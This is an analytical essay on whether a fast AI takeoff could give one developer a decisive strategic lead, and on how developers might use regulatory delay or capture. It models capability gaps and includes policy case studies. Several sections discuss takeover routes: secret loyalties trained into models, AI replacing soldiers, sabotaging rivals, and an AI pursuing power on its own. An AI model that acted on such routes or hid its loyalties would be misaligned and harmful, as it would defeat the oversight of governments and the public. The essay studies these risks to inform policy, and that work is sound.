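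But the company was learning too. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted an xAI manager who described the Southaven plan as a copy and paste of Colossus 1, and the second turbine fleet grew to about twice the size of the first. Slow law works if there is always another chance to act and the harm from missing one is bearable. People in Southaven lost sleep and breathed worse air while they waited, but a court could still order the turbines off next year. The disagreement about fast takeoff is largely about whether there would be another chance. A plaintiff who cut the time needed to bring a case from a year to six months would still miss a four-month takeoff.

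## Whether a year without rules could give one developer a decisive lead

A fast takeoff during a year without new rules might give one developer a decisive strategic advantage. The takeoff would have to fit within that year, one developer would have to pull far ahead of its rivals during it, and that developer would have to turn its better AI into power over a government. These conditions rest on different evidence, so support for one doesn't establish the others, and there is least evidence for the last.

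### Whether a year is long enough

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in the year after a company fully automates its AI research. No company has done that yet, so a year without rules that began today might include no takeoff.

A year without rules might give one developer a decisive lead if recent trends compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Better software is only one source of improvement, so software research must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two to three times. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, that speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the new pace, so Cotra guesses that the labour increase today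 is about tenfold, and informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. If faster researchers build better AI, which makes them faster again, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have had a strong reason to give them more chips, and that allowing for those chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The estimate uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the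 power of 0.55 times research chips to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same, and ten times as fast if it also grows tenfold. A software intelligence explosion gets no extra chips, so if extra chips caused half of the past year's acceleration, that year is a poor guide to such an explosion.

METR's estimate is uncertain, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Cotra's extrapolation is a good reason not to rule out a takeoff within a year, but it is too simple to use as a forecast.

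### A six-month lead in a four-month explosion

Two cyclists ride over a hill, staying one minute apart the whole way. The first pulls hundreds of metres ahead when she starts down the other side, and the distance shrinks again when the second follows her down.

An AI developer can have a lead in time and a lead in capability. The time lead is how long the follower takes to get to where the leader is now. The capability lead is the gap between their models today, which can be measured in years of progress at the recent pace. The two leads are equal when both developers move at that pace.

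Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader, and each developer makes three years of progress in the four months after it fully automates its research, then returns to the recent pace. Month zero is when the leader reaches full automation.

| Month | Leader's progress past full automation | Follower's progress | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 months short of it | 0.5 years |
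| 2 | 1.5 years | 4 months short | 1.8 years |
| 4 | 3 years | 2 months short | 3.2 years |
| 6 | 3.2 years | just reaches it | 3.2 years |
| 8 | 3.3 years | 1.5 years past | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 3.5 years | 3 years past | 0.5 years |

The leader stays six months ahead in time throughout, but the capability gap grows more than sixfold, stays there for two months and then shrinks back to its original size. For about five and a half months, the leader's models are more than two years ahead. The explosion alone doesn't make this larger gap permanent, so the leader's advantage is decisive only if it can do something in that period that its rivals can't undo afterwards. If a rule arrived in month ten, the two developers would be exactly as far apart as they had been before the explosion.

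The example resembles the "bumpy" scenario in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which the paper describes as fairly plausible. In that scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, equal to roughly three years of progress, and progress then slows until better or more numerous chips arrive. The paper also estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, so a leader could fit only one ordinary training run into the four months. The rest of its progress would have to come from shorter runs or improvements made after training.

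### Changing the assumptions

The result is quite sensitive to the inputs. In each row below, one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change to the example | Largest capability gap | Time with a gap above two years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.2 years | 5.5 months |
| the follower is one month behind | 9 months | none |
| the explosion keeps its speed for a whole year | 4.5 years | 13.5 months |
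| the three years of progress take a whole year | 1.5 years | none |
| the follower steals the leader's model in month two | 1.8 years | none |
| the leader publishes its methods in month four | 3.2 years | just under 5 months |
| rivals pool their chips and staff at month zero | 2.3 years | just under 2 months |

If the explosion lasts longer than the time lead, the gap peaks at the time lead multiplied by the speed. At nine times the recent pace, a six-month lead becomes a 4.5-year gap, and a one-month lead becomes a nine-month gap. The time lead therefore matters as much as the speed of the takeoff, although forecasters have written far more about speed. The 4.5-year gap requires nine years of progress in a single year, and Davidson and Houlden put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at only about 20%.

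Theft helps a follower more than anything else in the table, because the follower can use copies of a stolen model that can do AI research as automated researchers. This row is for a follower that has enough chips to run those copies and then advances at the leader's speed. A thief with a tenth of the chips would gain ground once and then fall behind again. Theft in month four would help less, because the leader would already have been more than two years ahead for nearly two months.

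Publishing the leader's methods would help rivals surprisingly little. If the leader explained everything in month four, rivals would still need about three months to train models using the new methods, so they would catch up in month seven instead of month ten. The leader is also unlikely to explain everything. Anthropic said it redacted METR's outside safety assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and a company that already does this would probably be even more careful during an explosion.

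The row on pooling assumes that two rivals of equal size immediately combine everything, which doubles their pace until they reach full automation three months after the leader. Real companies would take longer to combine, because they would first have to learn that the leader had started and then agree on who was in charge, and their lawyers would worry that antitrust law forbade pooling. If they shared only their chips for experiments, their software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast by Tadepalli's formula, which would make much less difference.

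### How far apart the leading developers are

Six months is longer than any recent gap between the leading American developers, at least among released models. The best public measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, so two points correspond to about one month.

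In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Google was therefore about six weeks behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the same publication. That was 5 points above the previous record, so Anthropic led that day by about two and a half months.

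These figures shift with release dates. Google's score had been 157 in early September, and it gained 9 points in about six weeks, or four and a half months' worth of progress. The September score probably understated the capability of the models Google had in its own data centres, since its researchers presumably didn't do all of that work in six weeks.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the overall index on its release but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering. A lead in programming probably matters more for a software intelligence explosion than a lead in mathematics.

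Developers of open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, are further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably more reliable, and the true gap may be longer than the index suggests.

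Unequal access to chips could widen these gaps during a takeoff. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese developer that reached full automation six months late would probably also have fewer chips, so its intelligence explosion would be slower and it would need more than four months to catch up.

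In the example, a time lead of six weeks to two and a half months produces a peak gap of roughly one to two years, which lasts about two months. That is a large advantage for a business, but it leaves little time to take over a country.

These scores all come from released models, though, and a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best model for its own research. METR's figures, about twice the old pace for Anthropic and 1.4 times for all developers together, are consistent with a larger internal gap. If the difference in pace is real, Anthropic gains at least seven months of old-pace progress on the others every year. The released models show no such gap yet, but benchmark scores are weak evidence about an advantage that a company is trying to hide.

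### Turning better AI into power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between competitors. In past technology races, rivals were typically months or a few years apart. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, one project will probably finish before any other starts. If it lasts months, others may or may not start before the first one finishes. Bostrom thinks a project with a large enough lead could then prevent anyone else from catching up and become the only power in the world that mattered.

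In the best historical test, a four-year lead was not decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built one. The American government had few bombs at first, many of its citizens would have hated a war to keep the monopoly, and it could not be sure of winning one without heavy losses. Bostrom accepts that human leaders often hold back for reasons like these, but argues that a superintelligent AI would have fewer of them, because it could plan with more confidence and its copies would not quarrel over who was in charge. His argument is strongest if the AI itself is pursuing power. If a company's executives are in control, they can still have doubts, and their employees can still object or tell a journalist.

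Davidson and colleagues argue that who holds power depends on what an intelligence explosion requires. If better software is enough, power goes to whoever already owns the best algorithms and the most chips, most likely in the United States and possibly in a single company. If progress also requires better chip designs, the firms and governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have influence because they control parts of the supply chain. If it requires many more chips, miners, builders and power companies also have influence, and the Gulf states and China could be well placed.

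They guess that a software explosion has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 75% if AI also improves chip technology and 90% if AI and robots also build the factories. The software explosion would concentrate power the most, and although it is the least likely to keep accelerating, it would happen first. A company could therefore have a few months of extreme advantage before the broader explosion began, and what it did in those months could decide who controlled the next stage.

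*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how such a company, or a politician working with it, might take power. People who seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for example, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, plotters would not need anyone else's cooperation.

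The paper describes several ways this might happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obeyed the head of state personally. A company's executives could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaved normally for government customers until the executives told it to do otherwise. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Only the last depends directly on a large capability gap.

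A secret loyalty is the hardest case to dismiss, because even a short lead could have lasting consequences. An executive might plant the loyalty in a model in month four, when nobody outside the company had a model good enough to find it, sell the model to the armed forces over the following years, and exploit the loyalty much later. But by month ten the trailing developer would have equally good models, and officials could use them to examine the one they had bought. The plot would then work only if nobody checked, or if even an equally capable model couldn't find the loyalty.

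Anyone who used AI to take power would have to trust it. A group that gave its models command of weapons and told them to override the government would have removed most of the people who could stop the models from pursuing any goals of their own.

### Factories, electricity and force

A developer whose lead consists of software would need weapons to defeat a government's army directly, and weapons factories take time to build and supply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the world would take about a year to make as many AI chips as it already has, and years to build a new chip factory. In the example, the leader is more than two years ahead for less than six months. It could design excellent drones in that time, but it would have to order the parts from companies that had other customers and could ask about the order.

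Better AI would shorten some of these delays. In Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario, a software explosion of at least six orders of magnitude improves technology so much that chip production soon begins to expand. That is at least twice as much progress as in the example, and the leader would still have to start with existing factories.

A developer could use a lead in hacking without building any factories. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It did not manage this with Chrome. GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind the best models in hacking ability, so a developer with a three-year lead could presumably do far more. It could steal its rivals' research or secretly damage their training runs.

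The two-developer example assumes that the leader does not sabotage the follower. If sabotage kept the follower from ever reaching full automation, the gap would not close in month ten and the lead would last. But sabotage would be a crime, and the leader would obviously benefit from it. The follower could disconnect its data centre from the internet and would have good reason to call the government.

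The government can physically stop the leader's AI because it runs in a data center at a known location. Officials can cut its electricity or send the police. Even a developer with its own turbines needs gas from another company's pipeline. Copies of the model might run elsewhere, but the developer could not quickly find another hundred thousand idle chips. As long as people loyal to the government control the data center's power supply and entrance, the developer can't override the state with a lead in software alone.

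The state could fail to use this advantage. Officials might not notice the explosion. If they did, they would have to agree that shutting down the country's best AI company is worth what the country would lose, perhaps while the company offers them cures for diseases or warns that China will catch up. They may also depend on the company's models. The Department of War took about seven months to move most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, even though other suppliers had comparable models. That move took longer than the period of extreme advantage in the example.

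A government might also be the developer's partner. A president who controlled both the AI and the state would already have the police and the power supply, and would not need to overcome the state. The people left to object would be judges, legislators, and any soldiers and officials whom AI had not yet replaced. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take this possibility as seriously as a coup by a company. Within a single year, it seems more plausible than a company coup because it doesn't require building new factories or defeating an army.

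### Rules that apply to every developer

None of this shows that a missing rule creates a lead. The leader in the example is ahead because it started six months earlier, and a rule that delayed every developer equally would leave it six months ahead.

Suppose a law required three months of safety tests before a company could use fully automated researchers. The leader would start its explosion in month three and the follower in month nine. The capability gap would again peak at 3.2 years, but three months later. Blocking the law would therefore not help the leader against its rivals, but it would help the leader against the government, which would have three months less to notice the explosion and respond.

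A pause that ends on a fixed date works differently. If the law banned fully automated research for three months from month zero, its wording would not single out the leader, but only the leader would have to stop, because the follower would not yet have reached that stage. The follower would keep working and cut the time lead to three months, and the capability gap would then peak at 2.3 years.

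Speed limits also narrow the gap. A law that held all developers to three times the recent pace would stretch the explosion over a year and reduce the largest gap to 1.5 years of progress. The leader would still be six months ahead, and for those six months the limit would slow only the leader. Tadepalli's argument favours a practical version of this, because limits on the chips used for research would most affect the companies with the most chips. A leader would have good reason to oppose either kind of limit.

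Other rules would widen the lead. A large developer can easily afford auditors and lawyers, but a small one might have to take engineers off research to deal with them. A restriction in one country would hold back only that country's developers, so a Chinese restriction would help an American leader and an American restriction would hurt it. An order against a single company would help all the others. So depending on the rule, a year of delay could help the leader a great deal, make no difference, or even help the company behind it.

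Some rules would make a lead harder to turn into power and might not slow research at all. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful systems among several institutions so that no small group has sole access. A leading developer that wanted power over the state might gain more from delaying a law like this than from delaying any other, while one that only wanted to sell better software would gain little.

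Reporting rules belong in the same group. The state's control over electricity and premises is useful only if officials know when to use it, so a weekly report on how much research AI was doing could change the outcome without changing the gap between developers. If the first report came in month two, officials would still have two months before the gap peaked. If lobbying delayed it by a year, both developers would have finished their intelligence explosions before officials read it.

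## How takeoff speed changes the value of regulatory capture

A developer that wanted to delay weekly reporting on its research by a year would need help from someone in government. The value of that help depends on how soon the developer expects to gain a decisive lead. A committee chair can hold up a bill for a year, but that doesn't help a company that will have gained its lead before the bill could pass.

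### What counts as capture

In the best-known theory of capture, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Governments can force people to do things, which no company can, and industries want to use that power. Stigler thought they mostly ask for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. For example, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

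Industries succeed at regulatory capture because each company has a lot at stake and each voter has very little. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. That was only about $25 per American, so hardly anyone had a reason to study them.

Stigler treats delay as a drawback of dealing with the government and doesn't list it among the favours an industry might seek. He cites a finding that the expense and slowness of official reviews added 5 to 6% to the price of some natural gas. The oil refiners wanted the government to act, but a leading AI developer in a fast takeoff might only want it to do nothing for a while, which is usually easier to arrange.

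Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article and that he overstated the power of business. Within about a decade of its publication, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, and companies had failed to stop a wave of environmental and consumer rules. Some of his evidence can also be explained without business influence. He found that states where railways carried freight over shorter distances had stricter limits on heavy trucks, and inferred that the railways were using the law against a competitor. But those states may have been more crowded, which makes heavy trucks more dangerous.

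*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more carefully, requiring both a policy that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. So it is not capture when a company persuades a regulator to adopt a good rule, or when officials think of a bad rule by themselves. Some industry influence is desirable, because companies know things about AI that regulators need to know.

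Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but many still worried about the industry's influence. They mostly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had emphasised rules that keep competitors out. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned companies setting the agenda, for example by warning of a race with China. They mentioned ordinary lobbying in 13, control of information in 9, and donations and gifts in 4.

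Only one interviewee mentioned deliberate obstruction of a procedure, suggesting that some companies might be slowing the bodies that write technical standards. The EU later cited late standards as its reason for postponing its high-risk duties, though that does not prove that any company caused the delay. The interviews took place before California or New York had passed its law on large developers, so companies did not yet have much to obstruct.

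In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. Most often, companies were trying to shape public debate, or were breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The researchers say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. A company that tells newspapers that regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy, but it may also be right in a particular case.

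Many people sincerely oppose AI rules, some because they fear capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because many other groups could try to sway it, including lawyers, universities and media companies whose business AI threatens. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators in a hurry will turn for expertise to the companies they want to regulate. A senator whom these arguments persuaded to vote against an AI bill would not have been captured. The useful test for capture is whether a senator would have voted the same way without a donation, a job offer or a one-sided briefing, though outsiders can rarely tell with confidence.

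### A simple model of delay

The following model is only an illustration. Let *L* be the time a rule would take if nobody obstructed it, *D* the delay that a developer manages to add, and *T* the time at which the developer reaches a decisive lead. All three run from the day that work on the rule begins. The delay changes the outcome only if

*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *D*

This means that the rule would have arrived before the lead, but the delay makes it too late. The times below are in months.

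| Measure | *L* | *D* | *T* | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 24 | 12 | 12 | worthless, because the statute would have come a year too late anyway |
| Statute | 24 | 12 | 30 | decisive, because the statute comes in month 36 instead of month 24 |
| Statute | 24 | 12 | 60 | only a postponement, because the statute still comes two years before the lead |
| Emergency order | a few days | 12 | 12 | decisive, because the order would otherwise have come in the first week |

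The model assumes that the rule would have prevented the lead. Many rules would not, especially if they slowed every developer equally.

No developer knows *T* in advance. Suppose a developer expects a decisive lead within a certain period and thinks every month equally likely. The next table gives the chance that a 12-month delay decides the outcome, assuming an order takes three days, an agency's rule 13 months and a statute 24 months.

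| Measure | Lead within 1 year | Lead within 2½ years | Lead within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 99% | 40% | 20% |
| Agency rule | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Statute | 0% | 20% | 20% |

A developer that expects to need up to five years to win gains as much from a helpful committee chair as from a helpful Commerce Secretary. If it expects to win within a year, the committee chair is of no use to it, and it would do best to put all its effort into the few officials who can sign an order. Even three months of inaction by those officials would have about a 25% chance of deciding the outcome.

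Those officials are also easier to influence discreetly. When a committee chair buries a popular bill, its sponsors can complain publicly. But if a Commerce Secretary decides not to send an is-informed letter, there is no draft to leak or vote to count. The official may not even need to be dishonest. He could ask for one more technical briefing, which the developer could take three weeks to prepare.

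Influence over legislators can still be valuable to a developer in a fast takeoff, because *T* is counted from the day work on the rule begins, not from the start of the takeoff. If a takeoff begins in 26 months and produces a decisive lead four months later, *T* is 30 months for a bill introduced today. Delaying that bill by a year could therefore decide the outcome of even a very fast takeoff, provided the developer secures the delay well before the takeoff begins.

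A developer could gain even more by weakening a standing rule before a takeoff begins. Suppose a reporting duty would let officials act in the first week of a takeoff, but a legislature removes it in an amendment that few people notice. If officials then need a new statute to get the information, the amendment has delayed them by about two years. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described similar attempts in Europe, where companies tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

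The model includes only one rule and one route, while real governments have several. Delaying a bill in Congress doesn't help a developer if a governor can still order a shutdown. *L* is the time along the fastest route that remains open, so a developer would have to obstruct every fast route. Federal preemption can close the state routes all at once, which makes it more valuable in a fast takeoff than its supporters usually assume.

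### A year of delay in practice

Governments have already granted delays of about a year. California's SB 1047 would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, but several AI companies opposed it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its milder successor took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU gave companies another 16 months to meet its main duties for high-risk AI systems. In both cases officials acted openly and gave reasons that a neutral person could accept.

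The TikTok law is a more striking example, because the delay came after Congress had passed it and the Supreme Court had upheld it. The bill's sponsors introduced it in March 2024, and President Biden signed a version of it seven weeks later. It banned the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the American business. ByteDance sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case. The ban took effect two days later, about ten and a half months after the bill was introduced.

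Nobody enforced the TikTok ban. The act let the president grant one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well advanced. President Trump instead told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban while his administration tried to arrange a sale, and he repeated the instruction four times. The last order is in the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, which also lists the earlier ones.

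| Date of the order | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

ByteDance and its partners closed a deal on 22 January 2026, one day before the last extension ran out. The ban had gone unenforced for just over twelve months, which is *D* in the model. If a law on AI developers went unenforced for as long while AI progressed at three times its recent pace, developers would make about as much progress as three years at the recent pace would bring before they had to obey the law.

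The ban mainly targeted the companies that distributed and hosted the app, and they needed more than a president's announcement to feel safe. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent them letters, and Lawfare reports that some described the government as "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them. Rozenshtein lists ten recipients, including Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The last executive order also promised that the Justice Department would never penalise anyone for what they had done during the delay.

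Steve Vladeck, in *165. TikTok and the Dispensing Power*, compares the refusal to enforce the TikTok law to the power English kings once claimed to exempt chosen people from the law, and he thinks Bondi's legal argument was nonsense. But the act let only the attorney general enforce it, and Trump's September order relied on that clause to warn that any state or private party who tried would be encroaching on the president's powers. A law that several states could enforce would have been harder to suspend. Legislators who want an AI law to work during a takeoff should probably avoid giving one official sole power to enforce it.

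The act eventually led to a sale, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX own a combined 45% of the new company, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The new company licenses TikTok's algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. It is debatable whether this deal complies with the act, which forbids cooperation with the former owner on operating a recommendation algorithm. But the act lets the president decide what counts as a proper sale, and Trump decided that this one qualified.

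It is not clear that anyone captured the president. Trump had demanded a sale himself in 2020, and about 170 million Americans used the app, which gave him an obvious political reason not to take it away. Oracle received one of Bondi's letters and later became a part-owner, which looks awkward but doesn't establish that it influenced the delay. Whatever his motive, the case matters for AI because a president was able to suspend a valid national security law for a year with five signatures.

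### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies spend heavily to influence the slow parts of government. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs funded largely by AI executives and investors spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben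 Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections.

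The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, based on filings with the election regulator. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore did not get an opponent of AI rules into that seat, though it may have discouraged other legislators from pursuing AI bills.

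After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Spending on safe seats hardly affects who wins, though it may earn some goodwill from people who will be in office next year.

All of this spending is small by the industry's standards. The $79 million would cover less than two days of the payments Anthropic has agreed to make for computing power at xAI's two Memphis data centres. A developer that thought a year's delay would give it a decisive lead could afford to spend far more. Current spending is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a developer would try to buy during a takeoff. It is also aimed mainly at legislators, who would matter least by then.

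### Evidence against capture

The industry has lost many of its recent political fights. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill despite a trade group's request for a veto. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost, but Republicans generally did badly that night, so AI may not have been the reason.

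Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day, Stan reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In Stigler's theory, an industry gets its way while voters aren't paying attention, but by late 2026 voters were paying attention to AI. A president who wanted to exempt an AI developer from the law would have less public support than Trump had for sparing TikTok.

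AI companies also want different things. In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor their models during training, while its president was funding a network that wants federal law to override state rules. Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. A takeoff might intensify this rivalry, because companies trailing the leader would benefit from any order that stopped the leader first. They would have good reason to tell the government what they knew, as Amazon did with Fable 5, although their reports would not be impartial.

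The executive branch's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the strongest evidence that developers do not control it. With the supply-chain designation and the June letter, officials acted against one of the country's leading developers, using the kind of fast-acting powers that would matter most in a takeoff.

But officials can be harsh to one company and friendly to its competitors. The industries Stigler described wanted the government to hold back their rivals, and an AI developer might want the same. In a takeoff, an order that stopped only its closest competitor could be worth more to the developer than a year without rules. Nothing in the public record shows that a competitor arranged either action against Anthropic for commercial reasons. Still, the two cases are stronger evidence that fast powers work than that they are safe from capture.

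### The industry's case for delay

The industry's best practical argument is that state laws conflict. A company with ten employees can't study fifty sets of rules, and each new definition of an AI system requires another legal opinion. If Congress is going to set one national standard, pausing state laws could save companies from building compliance systems they would soon have to replace.

This argument is weaker for the companies that could lead a takeoff. Few states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and the heavier duties in California and New York fall only on large companies. Those two laws are also similar enough that a company that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting an incident will also meet California's. Congress could remove the remaining conflicts by passing a national standard that takes effect on the same day as preemption, whereas a moratorium with no standard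 would remove the rules without replacing them.

Companies also argue that they sometimes can't comply yet. The EU's technical standards were not ready, so a company could have spent heavily on a system that failed to meet them. That is a good reason to postpone the duties that depend on those standards, but not a simple duty to tell the government how much of a company's research is done by AI.

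If a Chinese company were a month behind its American competitors, a three-month pause in the United States could give it the lead. The best Chinese models are currently further behind than that, so a short pause would only shrink the American lead, but a long one might end it. Competition with China is therefore a much better argument against an open-ended restriction than against a reporting rule, which barely slows anyone.

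How convincing all this is depends largely on *T*. If a decisive lead is at least five years away, a year's delay does little harm and may lead to a better law. If the lead could come in two and a half years, the same delay might take away the government's last chance to act. A developer that predicts superintelligence within two or three years can't easily argue that legislators should take their time.

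### Whether influence would last

An official who does a favour for an ordinary company might weaken some consumer protections. If he does one for an AI company during a takeoff, he might give up the government's ability to overrule the company, and with it his own power. Most officials would presumably stop helping once they understood this.

The Trump administration's behaviour in 2026 somewhat supports that view. Although it generally disliked AI regulation, it restricted Fable 5 about a day after hearing that the model might be dangerous.

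A corrupt bargain would also be hard to enforce. Companies usually reward helpful officials with donations or a good job later, and one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be highly sought after. A developer that expected to dominate the world could promise much more than a job. But once it had won, no court could make it keep its promise, so an official who understood that would want payment in advance or a share of control. A share of control would make the official a partner in something close to an AI-enabled coup, with no reason to change sides.

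Officials also have to find out what is at stake before they can react. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies withholding information about their models, and one mentioned "stonewalling or slow-walking" official questions. A developer can withhold information without any allies in government, especially if it keeps its best model for internal use.

In the TikTok case, understanding the stakes was not enough to produce prompt action. Congress had described the app as a national security threat, and the Supreme Court had accepted that the government could act on that threat. The president knew this but waited a year because the app was popular and a deal seemed possible. An AI developer whose products people used every day could offer the same reasons for waiting.

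Rozenshtein (2025) warned in *The TikTok ban that wasn't* that companies serving TikTok could still face large fines if the politics changed. That risk should make an ordinary company hesitate before relying on a friendly president. It would matter less to a developer that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage before the next election.

In a fast takeoff, a developer's influence over officials doesn't have to last long to be useful. An official who stops supporting the developer after six months is of little use if it needs five years to gain a decisive lead, but his support lasts long enough if the takeoff is over in four months.
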